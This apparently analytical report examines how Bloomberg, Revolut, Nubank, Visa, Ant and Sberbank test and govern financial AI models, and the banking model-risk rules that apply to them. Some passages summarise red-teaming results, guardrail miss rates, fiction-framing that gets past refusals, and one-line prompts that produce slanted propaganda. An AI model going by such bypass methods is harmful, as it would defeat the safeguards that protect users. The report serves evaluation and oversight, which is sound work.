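The team gathered test material in four red-teaming events. Participants with backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance attacked several unnamed question-answering systems, which drew on sources such as news and company filings. At least three trained annotators labelled most of the examples. The events produced 10,400 inputs, 5,898 of them unsafe, and 7,340 outputs, 772 of them unsafe.

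About one output in ten was therefore unsafe. This is not an attack success rate, because many of the inputs were harmless and a built-in filter stopped some attacks from producing any output. The figures still provide much more safety information than anything Bloomberg published about BloombergGPT.

Gehrmann and colleagues then ran the material through four freely available guardrails, which are separate models that flag risky inputs or outputs. They tried each guardrail with its normal instructions and with instructions expanded to cover the financial categories. They also checked how many of 649 ordinary business questions written by experts each one flagged.

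| Guardrail | Unsafe inputs caught, normal instructions | Unsafe inputs caught, expanded instructions | Ordinary questions flagged, expanded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 32.8% |

With normal instructions, every guardrail caught less than a quarter of the unsafe inputs. Almost all the guardrails let through "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a fund that tracks the American stock market. With expanded instructions, ShieldGemma caught more unsafe inputs but also flagged a third of ordinary questions, which would make a product unusable. Even a false-alarm rate of one per cent can be too high, because if only one query in 10,000 is malicious, the guardrail blocks about 100 harmless queries for each malicious one it catches.

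The evidence on bias remains weak. The red-teaming events produced only 10 unsafe inputs about discrimination and 46 with offensive language, because the organisers did not target those categories and participants were reluctant to try them. These are too few to show how well a guardrail handles such inputs, and Bloomberg had already left the question of bias open in 2023. The study also leaves out consumer finance, including credit scoring.

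Gehrmann and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, including people who review flagged conversations and can suspend a user. Gehrmann, who also worked on BloombergGPT, is Bloomberg's head of responsible AI in the office of the chief technology officer, according to TWIML AI's *RAG Risks* (2025). Bloomberg has not disclosed whether the role includes the power to stop a launch.

Bloomberg has since used the findings in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Bloomberg warned that general-purpose guardrails miss most of the financial risks it tested. It also argued that firms can usually manage AI by updating their existing governance, and asked the board not to make its recommended practices too prescriptive. The warning is based on published evidence, but the request for flexibility is more a matter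 of opinion, and Bloomberg has a commercial interest in it because it sells AI tools to financial firms.

### Netflix and the harms of recommendation

Netflix also trains large models, but uses them to choose what to show people. According to ZenML's *Foundation Model for Personalized Recommendation at Scale*, Netflix built a recommendation model from hundreds of billions of interactions by more than 300 million users. It is trained much like a language model, but predicts a member's next interaction instead of the next word. ZenML also reports that Netflix increased the model's size from millions to billions of parameters over two and a half years.

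A recommendation model, like a bank's transaction model, receives no harmful requests to refuse. It could still do harm, for instance by encouraging compulsive viewing or showing a child something unsuitable.

*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Netflix system that ranks the whole catalogue for each member. Netflix adapted an open-source language model rather than pretraining one from scratch. Software writes out the member's viewing history in words, along with details such as country and device, and the model scores every title. The team trains the model not to favour popular titles too heavily and prevents it from recommending anything outside the catalogue. Both measures improve the recommendations, but neither is aimed at preventing harm.

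The closest thing to a protection for members is the goal of the ranking, which Li and colleagues want to serve long-term satisfaction and retention "rather than short-term engagement alone". However, long viewing sessions count as positive examples in training, so the model could recommend more of the programmes that a member regretted watching for hours. Retention is an imperfect guide too, since people can keep paying for a service they wish they used less. Li and colleagues name no measure of harm to members when they describe the training objective, which combines ranking, language modelling and a group of "miscellaneous" goals.

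## Revolut and the payment companies: models trained on customers' transactions

Transaction models, like Netflix's recommendation model, learn from customers' past behaviour, but banks use their results to decide who gets a loan and which payments to stop. Revolut described its model, PRAGMA, in April 2026. The bank tested it on six main tasks: predicting loan defaults, detecting fraud, estimating whether a customer will be profitable, recognising subscriptions, recommending products, and predicting whether someone who abandoned a credit application will open a message about it.

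### From bank records to a score

PRAGMA reads a customer's history as a series of events, such as card payments, transfers, trades, visits to pages in the app and messages from the bank. Ostroukhov and colleagues divide each event into fields, each with a key, a value and a time. For an email from the bank, one field might have the key "Channel", the value "email" and the time 19:20:18 on 7 April 2024.

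Software then turns these parts into tokens. Each of about 60 keys has its own token. Amounts go into percentile buckets, which preserve a payment's approximate size but not the exact sum. Common labels, such as merchant categories, get one token each, while free text, such as a payment description, is split into word fragments.

The model receives time as a number rather than a token. If an event happened *t* seconds before the customer's latest one, the number is 8 × ln(1 + *t*/8). A gap of one day becomes about 74 and a gap of one year about 121. This compression preserves fine differences between recent events and keeps very old ones from dominating. Separate inputs give the hour, the day of the week and the day of the month.

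One part of the network processes each event separately. Another processes the customer's profile, which includes the account plan, service region, balance band and the dates of milestones such as the first deposit. A third combines their outputs into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the whole history.

During pretraining, the software hides 15 per cent of individual tokens, 10 per cent of whole events and all the values under 10 per cent of the keys, and the model has to predict what is missing. It can predict a hidden merchant category, for example, from the rest of that payment, the surrounding events and the customer's profile. Nobody needs to label the data, because the original records contain the right answers.

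To build a credit score, Revolut uses past customers whose outcomes it knows to fit a simple formula that converts embeddings into a probability of default within 12 months. Fitting takes a couple of minutes and leaves PRAGMA unchanged. For better results, the bank also trains extra weights, equal to 2 to 4 per cent of the model. It can build a fraud score in the same way from past cases of fraud.

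The training data came from 26 million user records in 111 countries. The records contain 24 billion events, or 207 billion tokens, from 25 months between 2023 and 2025. Revolut trained versions of the model with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters.

### Large gains over an unknown baseline

Ostroukhov and colleagues compared the largest version with models that Revolut had built for each task:

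| Task | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | PR-AUC | +130.2% |
| Credit scoring | ROC-AUC | +12.4% |
| Fraud detection | Precision | +16.7% |
| Fraud detection | Recall | +64.7% |
| Recognising subscriptions | F1 | +5.6% |
| Predicting profitability | ROC-AUC | +2.6% |
| Detecting money laundering | F0.5 | −47.1% |

ROC-AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who repays. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. PR-AUC, or average precision, summarises the share of customers flagged as risky who default, across all possible cut-offs. Its maximum is also 1, but guessing scores only the default rate, which is usually low.

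The published gains imply that the older credit model's ROC-AUC was at most 0.89 and its PR-AUC at most 0.43, because neither measure can exceed 1. They give no useful lower limit. A 130 per cent improvement in PR-AUC could be a rise from 0.05 to 0.115, in which case most of the people the new model flags would have repaid, or from 0.40 to 0.92, in which case few would. An outsider cannot tell which is closer to the truth. Even the absolute score would not show how many people Revolut wrongly refuses, because that depends on the cut-off the bank chooses.

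The size of the gain also depends on how good the older model was. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) reports that nuFormer, a transaction model from the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, improved AUC for credit defaults by 1.25 per cent, and describes this as three times the typical gain from a successful update. Revolut's ROC-AUC gain is about ten times as large. PRAGMA may be exceptional, Revolut's older model may have been weak, or the two banks' tasks may differ too much to compare.

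Ant International, the payment group behind Antom, has published absolute figures, which are more informative. From June to October 2026 it randomly assigned payments to its new model or one of two older ones. For the first eight weeks the models only scored payments, and Ant later checked which payments had turned out badly. When each model could flag the riskiest 0.5 per cent of payments, the new one caught 29.8 per cent of the bad ones and missed about 70 per cent, while the older models caught 16.5 and 7.4 per cent, according to *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*.

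Ant does not report how many honest customers are affected. If one payment in a thousand were fraudulent, the model would flag 5,000 of every million payments and catch about 298 of the 1,000 frauds, so about 4,700 of the flags would fall on legitimate payments. The true number depends on the fraud rate, which Ant has not disclosed. The company reports that the new model cut its overall loss rate by 37.9 per cent relative to the weaker of the older models, but that figure measures the benefit to Ant and its merchants, not the inconvenience to customers.

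PRAGMA did poorly at detecting money laundering because it reads each customer's history separately, while launderers move money through networks of accounts. Revolut's existing system uses links between customers and already had plenty of data to learn from. The comparison used only the simple formula on top of PRAGMA, so further training might have narrowed the gap, but PRAGMA would still have lacked those links. Publishing this failure was useful because another bank might otherwise have assumed that a model so good at detecting fraud would also detect laundering.

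Ant's model includes a map of connections between users. The map helps the model catch organised fraud, but could also make someone look suspicious because they share a device or network with a fraudster. Ant does not report how often this happens.

### Pseudonymised or anonymised data

Ostroukhov and colleagues call each training record a "pseudonymised event history", but in the next paragraph they write that all the data is "fully anonymised". The two terms have very different consequences in data-protection law.

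Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company pseudonymises data when it replaces names and other direct identifiers, but someone with extra information, such as a key linking codes to customers, could still trace the records back to them. The data remains personal data for the company that holds the key, so the company needs a legal basis for using it, and customers have rights over it, including access and, in some circumstances, erasure. The regulation does not apply to anonymous data, which no longer relates to anyone identifiable. Britain's rules make the same distinction.

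The choice of word therefore affects whether a Revolut customer could object to the bank training on their history. Erasure would be especially difficult because the bank cannot easily remove a record's influence from a trained model, even after deleting the record from its database.

Revolut uses a profile ID to find a customer's history when it scores them, so the data must be personal at that stage. It may have cut the link to customers' identities before pretraining. Even if it did, someone who knew when and where a person made a few payments might be able to pick out that person's history, because a record can contain up to 6,500 events with precise times. Grouping amounts into buckets makes this harder, but Revolut did not remove outliers or rare words, so unusual customers, who are the easiest to identify, stayed in the data.

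Visa's research shows how much a payment history can reveal without a name. One version of its TransactionGPT model was trained only on restaurant payments and given no location data. Its first guess at the city of a cardholder's next restaurant was still right 42 per cent of the time, and its top 50 candidates, out of 500,000 restaurants, included the exact one 45.6 per cent of the time. *TransactionGPT* defends the experiment on the grounds that the input contains no personally identifiable information, that Visa keeps the data and weights secure, and that the task reflects collective patterns. Good security makes misuse by outsiders less likely, but a prediction of where a particular cardholder will eat next is still information about that person, even without a name attached.

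### Tests that suit a transaction model

Useful tests of PRAGMA would examine the personal data it was trained on and the decisions based on its scores. Jailbreak tests do not apply because PRAGMA does not receive requests that it could refuse.

The most important check is to compare error rates between groups of customers, because the average can improve while one group fares much worse. Suppose a new model cuts wrong decisions from 10 to 8 per cent for most customers but doubles them to 20 per cent for the remaining twentieth. The overall error rate still falls to 8.6 per cent.

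PRAGMA's inputs give good reason to check. In the smallest version, adding the customer's profile raised PR-AUC for credit scoring by 31.8 per cent and recall for fraud by 85.6 per cent. The profile includes the account plan and service region, which could stand in for wealth or nationality. In the medium version, adding a separate language model to read payment descriptions raised PR-AUC for credit scoring by 16.1 per cent. These descriptions can also reveal a donation to a mosque or a bill from a fertility clinic.

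Banks often do not record customers' religion or ethnicity, which makes some comparisons difficult. Revolut could still compare countries, age groups, and customers with long and short transaction histories. History length matters because these models have very little data on new customers. In one of Ant's datasets, 77 per cent of the scored payments had no earlier history.

A second kind of harm comes from a model memorising its customers' transactions. To test for this, testers could hide details in the histories of people in the training data and of similar people outside it, then have the model fill them in. If the model were much more accurate for the first group, it would have memorised some of their details. Testers should also try to reconstruct payments from the embeddings, since a company may share these more widely than the original records. Visa's *TREASURE* paper promotes this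 use, saying that embeddings can support other applications "without requiring access to the raw transaction data". This protects cardholders only if nobody can reconstruct their purchases from the embeddings.

Nubank reports more on drift than the other companies. It compares recent data with the training data for every input field, and it tracks changes in total spending and in the number of transactions per customer. It tested nuFormer on the six months after the training period, and the model kept its advantage throughout. But the bank needs six months to learn whether a customer has fallen behind on payments, so it would be slow to detect a sudden rise in wrong decisions. Partly because of this delay, Nubank did not run a live comparison of every version before using nuFormer for all customers in one market. The model informs credit decisions for more than 100 million people there.

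Revolut tested the narrower problem of its systems sometimes receiving the latest events late. When the team removed the events that a long delay would hide, fraud precision and recall each fell by no more than 0.2 per cent, and the credit measures by no more than 0.9 per cent. These results are reassuring for day-to-day operation, but they do not indicate how PRAGMA would perform in a recession.

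Fraud models have determined opponents, so a form of red-teaming would suit them. Ant describes someone who changed cards after a rejection, changed both card and device after another, and succeeded on the third attempt, two minutes after the first. Other fraudsters build up a routine-looking history before misusing an account. Staff could imitate these tactics and publish how often they succeed. Ant shows that its model separates the two patterns but does not publish such a rate.

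Explanation is harder to test. Lenders have traditionally used features such as average spending, which staff can understand and explain to customers. Nubank found that it could drop 90 per cent of the hand-made transaction features that nuFormer had made redundant, with no loss of performance. This reduces maintenance, but a refusal then depends partly on an embedding whose numbers have no plain meaning. Wu and Huang call such embeddings "opaque to credit policy". The objection is reasonable, although their employer, Slope, uses a competing approach. Nubank also keeps features from other sources, including credit bureau scores, so some of its reasons should still be easy to explain.

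The companies differ in how far they had taken their models and in what they disclosed:

| Model | Stage described | Main evidence | Monitoring for drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAGMA (Revolut) | Tests on past data | Relative changes only | Not mentioned |
| nuFormer (Nubank) | In use for over 100 million people | Relative changes, including a later six-month period | Reported |
| TREASURE (Visa) | Not yet fully deployed | 111% better on an undisclosed measure of abnormal behaviour | Not mentioned |
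| TransactionGPT (Visa) | Compared with a model in use | 22% better on an undisclosed measure of anomalies; absolute accuracy for predicting purchases | Not mentioned |
| Antom 3-in-1 (Ant) | In live use | Randomised trial with some absolute figures | Not mentioned |

None of the five papers mentions error rates by demographic group, an attempt to extract customers' data, or completed validation by people independent of the developers. Nvidia employees co-wrote PRAGMA, but they were not independent because they helped build the model. Visa's researchers describe a process that includes parallel validation and regulatory review but give no results from either. Ant writes that it is "committed to independent auditing" but names no auditor, and it withholds details of its architecture and datasets that an outside expert would need.

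These tests may have been done but not published. Banking supervisors commonly expect banks to validate their important models, and research papers are mainly for engineers who want to know how a design performs. Revolut could still publish differences in error rates between groups without revealing the absolute figures it considers commercially sensitive.

Ant has also published the only absolute scores for PRAGMA's design. On a public set of 24 million synthetic card transactions, Ant measured an average precision of 0.341 for PRAGMA, 0.383 for its own model and 0.216 for TransactionGPT. Ant presumably trained its own copies of PRAGMA and TransactionGPT, since neither Revolut nor Visa has released its weights. The scores are useful for comparing architectures, but they don't measure how often Revolut's own model is wrong about real customers.

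### One flaw, six uses

Revolut wants PRAGMA to replace several separate models. A single model is cheaper to maintain, but one mistake in it can spread to several tasks. If its embeddings misrepresented the irregular income of seasonal workers, a worker could be refused credit, flagged for fraud and rated as unprofitable at the same time, because every add-on starts from the same embedding. Separate models would also make mistakes, but they would be less likely to make the same one about the same person.

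A bank with one shared model can concentrate its testing on it, and a single repair can benefit every use. Six separate models could easily be worse if they were neglected. But a change to a shared model that helps one use may harm another. Adding a language model improved Revolut's credit scoring but reduced the quality of its product recommendations by 6.4 per cent. Revolut noticed because it tested both uses, and it kept the language model optional.

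Visa found a starker trade-off in TREASURE, a model that learns both to detect abnormal behaviour and to predict details of the next purchase. With the developers' preferred weighting of these goals, its performance on abnormal behaviour was 212 per cent of the deployed system's. When all the goals contributed equally, that fell to about 18 per cent, but the model got better at predicting the city of the next purchase. A team that used the model only to predict the city would therefore have chosen the version that was much worse at detecting abnormal payments.

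Flaws can also enter through shared data. Nubank discovered that when customers repaid "buy now, pay later" purchases early, its systems changed the timestamps of the original transactions. The records of past transactions therefore included later information, which can make a model perform better in testing than in use. Nubank found the fault by automatically comparing current records with older snapshots, and it now trains on transactions as they were recorded on the date of each decision. It also pretrained a separate model for a second country, so a flaw learned from one country's data won't necessarily affect the other country's model.

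Revolut's results suggest that it could use a separate model for the most consequential decisions and keep most of the benefit. The medium version of PRAGMA improved PR-AUC for credit scoring by 98 per cent over the older model. It improved on the same design trained for credit scoring alone, without pretraining, by only 13 per cent, which implies that the separate model would still have beaten the older one by about 75 per cent. Shared pretraining helped more with abandoned credit applications, where Revolut had little data.

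A bank could therefore use the shared model for marketing and keep a separate one for loans, or run both on loan applications and have staff review the cases where the models' results differ. Training the second model would cost more, and any errors in the underlying records would still affect it.

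## Sberbank: a bank that releases a general-purpose chatbot model

Sberbank pretrains a family of language models called GigaChat that will attempt almost any request, whereas Revolut's model can only score Revolut's customers. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run the largest GigaChat model.

### The current models and their licences

Sberbank released GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026. The larger version has 708 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion of them for each token, according to *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (Antipov, 2026). Sberbank released its weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them, including in commercial products. The developers' example setup needs 16 Nvidia H100 chips, so few people could run the model at home, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent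 the hardware.

A smaller version has 37 billion parameters and runs on a single H100. Its special licence lets individuals use it for free. The weaker model therefore has the stricter terms, which suggests that Sberbank chose them for commercial rather than safety reasons.

Sberbank promotes GigaChat 4 mainly as an agent. The bank told CNews that the model can work for several hours without the user, planning a task, using code, files and outside services, and correcting its own mistakes (*Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4*, 2026). In the developers' own tests, it fixed 80.9 per cent of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified and completed 71.3 per cent of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. It scored 23.9 per cent on difficult academic questions, well below the 43.4 per cent scored by China's DeepSeek 4.1.

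Its improvement over its predecessor is less clear. Antipov gives GigaChat 3.5 Ultra a score of 64.7 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, but that model's card on Hugging Face, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, lists 42.6 per cent. The higher figure may come from a different test setup or from the model's reasoning version. Sberbank announced that version in September, according to Ведомости's *«Сбер» выпустил первую в России открытую модель ИИ с режимом рассуждений* (2026).

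When Sberbank published *GigaChat Family* in June 2025, it offered its strongest models only through its own services and released the weights of three versions of a 20-billion-parameter model. It now releases the weights of its flagship as well, so people can run that model without the safeguards that exist only in Sberbank's services.

*GigaChat Family* and the GigaChat 3.5 Ultra card describe models earlier than GigaChat 4, which has its own technical report. Sberbank may therefore have run tests before the November release that the older documents do not mention.

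### Safety training and refusals

For the 2025 models, Sberbank collected about 4.4 trillion tokens of web text. Software sorted the pages by language and then picked out educational and informative ones. This probably removed some abusive text, but *GigaChat Family* does not mention a filter for dangerous content or personal details. The GigaChat team acknowledges that the data may contain stereotypes and calls thorough evaluation "crucial".

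After pretraining, professional annotators judged example conversations on several criteria, including accuracy and safety. The team fine-tuned one of the open models on about 250,000 examples, which it divides into nine categories, such as science, translation and text editing. The categories cover all the examples, and none of them is safety. Some safety examples may be among the "chats", which make up a tenth of the total, but outsiders can't tell how many.

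The team then used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer the better of two answers to the same request. The standard version rewards a wider gap in likelihood between the two answers, which a model can achieve by making the worse answer less likely without making the better one more likely. The team found that this led to invented facts and unstable behaviour, so it weighted the two answers separately to favour improving the better one.

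The results include a small safety test, the "harmless" part of the Russian test ruHHH, in which the model has to pick the less harmful of two answers. Every published score is a multiple of 1/58, so this part evidently has 58 questions.

| Model | Score | Correct out of 58 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.948 | 55 |
| GigaChat 2 MAX (hosted only) | 0.948 | 55 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.931 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.862 | 50 |
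| GigaChat-A3B-instruct 1.5 (open weights) | 0.793 | 46 |
| GigaChat-A3B-instruct (open weights) | 0.759 | 44 |
| GigaChat-A3B-base (open weights) | 0.552 | 32 |

GigaChat 2 MAX matched the human score and beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by one question. The downloadable models scored clearly lower, perhaps partly because they were smaller. Preference training, which produced version 1.5, raised the score by only two questions.

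Recognising the safer of two answers is also much easier than refusing a persistent user. A model could get a perfect score and still explain how to make a poison if a user presented the request as fiction. The test therefore does not give a refusal rate, and the paper reports no measure of over-refusal.

The base model had only been pretrained, and it gave 32 correct answers, barely more than the 29 expected from guessing. Sberbank has also published a base version of GigaChat 4. Researchers value base models because they can add their own training, but someone with bad intentions can also start from one and would have no safety training to overcome.

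Sberbank seems to use "alignment" mostly to mean giving answers that people like, whereas Anthropic's alignment tests look for deception and other misconduct. The "Alignment" section of the GigaChat 3.5 Ultra card lists four stages of training after pretraining. The last stage rewards the model for its better answers, and Sberbank says it improved instruction following and results in head-to-head comparisons with other models. The card gives 15 test results for the finished model, in areas such as coding, mathematics and general knowledge, but no refusal rates. In the 2025 paper, the limitation listed under "Alignment Preferences" is that answers may be too long for some users.

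### Red-teaming and dangerous capabilities

Neither the 2025 paper nor the GigaChat 3.5 Ultra card mentions red-teaming or gives an attack success rate. Sberbank may do this testing privately, though SB Intuitions, a comparable company, has described its own publicly.

The two documents do not mention a dangerous-capability evaluation either. The closest test is CyberMetric, a set of questions about cybersecurity, on which GigaChat 2 MAX scored 83.2 per cent. The paper presents a high score as an achievement, which it is for a company that wants help defending its systems. But CyberMetric tests knowledge about security and doesn't measure whether a model can break into a network.

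GigaChat 4's command-line results make the question more pressing, because an attacker also needs to run a series of commands, notice failures and try again. A reasonable counterargument is that similar models are already available, and an attacker who has a better one gains little from GigaChat 4. In the developers' own comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.0, GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of GigaChat 4 at 71.7 per cent, and Mistral 4 Large was clearly ahead at 77.8 per cent.

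That argument could justify a fairly light cyber test, but it holds only where GigaChat has no advantage. Sberbank designed the models to be strong in Russian, so someone would have to test directly whether they might be unusually good at writing scam messages to Russian speakers.

### Outside tests and political bias

The Russian benchmark MERA includes several safety-related tasks. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, an earlier flagship, came 22nd overall, 20th on hate speech, 27th on ruHHH and 65th on ethics, according to MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026). These ranks only compare the model with others on the list, so 65th place could reflect poor moral judgement or a score just slightly below those of many other models.

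MERA is also not fully independent of Sberbank. Alena Fenogenova supervised research for the GigaChat paper and is the first author of the paper that introduced MERA. This overlap is no reason to distrust the scores, since competitors rank above GigaChat on MERA, but they don't count as outside testing.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), an independent study, examined how models answer questions about political figures. It separates "hard censorship", meaning refusal, from "soft censorship", meaning an answer that leaves out important facts. GigaChat and its Russian rival YandexGPT stood out for refusing often. Russian models also tended to refuse questions about Chinese political figures more often than other models did.

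The study says it may have overestimated omissions by non-Western models, because a panel of mostly Western models decided which facts belonged in an answer. The finding about refusals does not depend on that panel, so it is more reliable.

A much smaller test gave a different impression. In *iva's shortform*, LessWrong forum user iva put 21 politically sensitive questions, such as who started the war in Ukraine, to the downloadable version of GigaChat 3. In English the model refused two and gave no answers counted as pro-Russian. In Russian it refused three and gave three pro-Russian answers. The Chinese model Qwen3, asked 21 questions sensitive in China, gave 19 answers favouring the Chinese Communist Party in each language.

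iva called this "a very quick check". Claude wrote the questions and classified the answers, and the two models faced different questions. The gap between three and 19 is still large enough to suggest that GigaChat 3's weights were less slanted than Qwen3's. The difference between English and Russian is only a few answers and could be chance, although it would matter if it held up, because most of GigaChat's users presumably write in Russian.

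*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) tested which countries models side with in international disputes. In one version, the researchers told the models in Russian to answer as a Chinese patriot. GigaChat-Max sided with China against Britain in 100 per cent of cases, Qwen2.5 in 94.7 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick in 89.5 per cent. When the researchers also told the models to avoid bias, Llama's figure fell to 73.7 per cent and GigaChat's stayed at 100.

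This result is weak evidence about GigaChat's default views, because the model was following an instruction to be partisan. But it does suggest that anyone running a propaganda account could get consistently slanted answers with one line of text.

### Release decisions, filters and monitoring

*GigaChat Family* reports that the team chose among versions of a model saved during training by comparing them on benchmarks, mostly of ability, and that the final version was not always the best. This is a sensible way to pick a model, but it does not show whether the model is safe to release. Neither the paper nor the GigaChat 3.5 Ultra card gives criteria for delaying a release or names the person who decides.

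Written criteria would be especially useful at a company that launches products at public events, because a team that finds a problem a week before the event has a strong incentive to call it minor. Sberbank presented GigaChat 4 at its AI Journey conference with new image and video models, as Ведомости reported in *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026).

The hosted service has a safeguard that the downloadable weights lack. In its ethics statement, the GigaChat team says that the API, which lets other software use the models, has a "censorship filter" against inappropriate content. The team says in the same paragraph that the research should not contribute to censorship. It presumably means different things by the word, but it does not explain which topics the filter blocks.

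Developers can find little about GigaChat's content filter elsewhere. Software for connecting to GigaChat, documented on the Russian code-sharing site GitVerse, has a setting that turns on a profanity filter. Sber's *API Reference* does not describe any content filter, but its examples use an old version of the model, so it may be out of date. A company building a customer-service tool on GigaChat would have to find the filter's limits by trial and error.

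The filter could also help explain why the study of political figures found so many refusals and iva found so few. If the hosted service intercepts sensitive questions before the model answers, the same model would refuse less often when people run it on their own machines. The two tests cannot confirm this because they used different questions and different versions of GigaChat. Sberbank could easily check by running the same questions with and without the filter.

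Some Russian officials want such filters to block more. Alexander Shoitov, a deputy digital minister, said in April 2026 that AI should have "censorship at the input and output", according to www1.ru's *AI in Russia to be restricted* (2026). A filter can block instructions for making a weapon or questions about a war, and the user sees a refusal in both cases. Publishing the blocked categories would let people tell the difference. Filters on Sberbank's own servers would not affect copies of the model that people run themselves from the open weights.

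Monitoring also has both benefits and risks. Saved transcripts helped Anthropic find its cybersecurity incidents, but users in Russia have more reason to fear such records. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt*, a critical account of a planned AI law, notes that law enforcement can get access to the servers of companies such as Sberbank and that the law would make users liable for "improper" queries. Users who worry about this may avoid reporting a harmful answer, because the report would reveal what they had asked.

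Neither the 2025 paper nor the GigaChat 3.5 Ultra card describes monitoring for misuse or a channel for reporting harm.

### Banking rules and a public chatbot

Sberbank adopted its own AI ethics principles in 2021. Under them, its AI systems should be transparent, predictable, reliable and under human control, and the bank should use them responsibly and without bias. The principles are voluntary, so a customer could not sue merely because a GigaChat model fell short of them.

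The Bank of Russia, the country's central bank, published an AI ethics code for the financial market in July 2025. It asks firms to put people first, treat customers fairly, be open about their use of AI, keep systems safe and reliable, and manage the risks. For example, firms should tell customers when they are dealing with AI. The code is a non-binding recommendation. It also concerns financial services, so it is much better suited to a chatbot that advises Sberbank customers on loans than to the risk that someone downloads GigaChat 4 and uses it to write malware.

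Banks have long tested models, but mostly the kind used in lending. A bank knows what a credit model should predict, can compare its predictions with actual defaults, and can withdraw it if it performs badly. This approach does not work well for an open chatbot like GigaChat, because no data set records every harmful use, some users try to make it misbehave, and Sberbank cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. GigaChat's risks are those of a frontier lab's product, so Sberbank needs red-teaming and capability tests in addition to its usual model risk management.

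Sberbank has an advantage over most AI companies because its fraud staff see how criminals deceive Russian bank customers, including by posing as the bank. The staff could run GigaChat from its open weights, without the hosted filter, ask it to write the phone scripts and messages these criminals use, and publish how often it complied.

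## What banking supervisors expect of a bank's own models

Banks used statistical models to price loans and calculate their capital long before any of them trained a foundation model, and supervisors developed a procedure, called model risk management, for controlling the risks of these models. A bank lists every model it uses, rates its importance and documents how it works. Staff who did not build the model then challenge and validate it. A responsible person or committee approves it for a stated use, and the bank monitors it until the model is retired.

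The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and it was the standard American guidance for fifteen years. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning that objective, informed people examine a model critically, identify its limitations and get it changed. This challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on the model's launch, and no influence if the product team can ignore their warnings.

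### The American guidance since April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and most of the procedure. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance covers AI models other than generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies left out because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore applies to a model like Revolut's PRAGMA, which produces scores, but not to a bank's chatbot. A bank could argue that a model like Visa's TransactionGPT is generative, and so exempt, because it can generate payments as well as flag them, even if it did the same job as a model that is clearly covered.

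The guidance is also explicitly non-binding. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Independent validation is therefore not a general legal requirement for American banks, but some models face binding rules. The FDIC (2024) noted in its version of the 2011 guidance that the capital rules for banks using "advanced approaches" contained explicit validation requirements. A fraud or marketing model could easily fall outside those requirements.

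The agencies have also relaxed their expectations about who validates a model. They still want reviewers to be independent enough to stay objective, but they now write that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. The consultancy Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* describes this as a more flexible approach to organisational independence. The flexibility makes sense for a bank where only a few people understand large neural networks, but it also makes it easier for close colleagues of a model's developers to approve it.

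In November the OCC partly filled the gap on generative AI with a framework for its examiners, the staff who inspect banks. The framework uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests grading a system by the possible consequences of failure, how much it can do on its own and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach is sensible because harm to customers comes from what a system does.

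However, the framework creates no new obligations. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises it almost entirely in terms of what a bank "may" do. In April the agencies had also announced a formal request for information on banks' use of AI. The Financial Express explains that such a request gathers views before the agencies decide whether to act, and imposes no rules.

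### Britain and Singapore

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, has instead tightened its expectations. The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) sets out five principles for managing models, which took effect on 17 May 2024 for firms with the regulator's approval to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. Since 16 April 2026, the day before the American agencies issued their looser text, the PRA has also expected these firms to judge their stress-test models against SS1/23, according to its *LIAF01/26* (2026). By August, the PRA's online rulebook noted that there was a newer version of SS1/23.

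Whether SS1/23 covers a bank depends on how the bank calculates its capital, so a digital bank could train a billion-parameter credit model and still fall outside the statement. Forvis Mazars' *Model risk management* notes that the PRA only invites such firms to consider the principles.

Under SS1/23, whoever approves a model should make sure that the bank acts on the validators' recommendations, according to KPMG (2023). Firms also need procedures for a model that performs badly, and an independent review of any manual adjustments they make to its results.

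The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) adopted its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, the guidelines on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on model life cycle controls, staff and skills take effect on 7 October 2028. MAS originally proposed a 12-month transition, according to Techgoondu (2025).

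### One transaction model with six uses

Suppose a large American bank trains a shared model like PRAGMA and uses its embeddings for the six main tasks that Revolut tested, with a small add-on for each.

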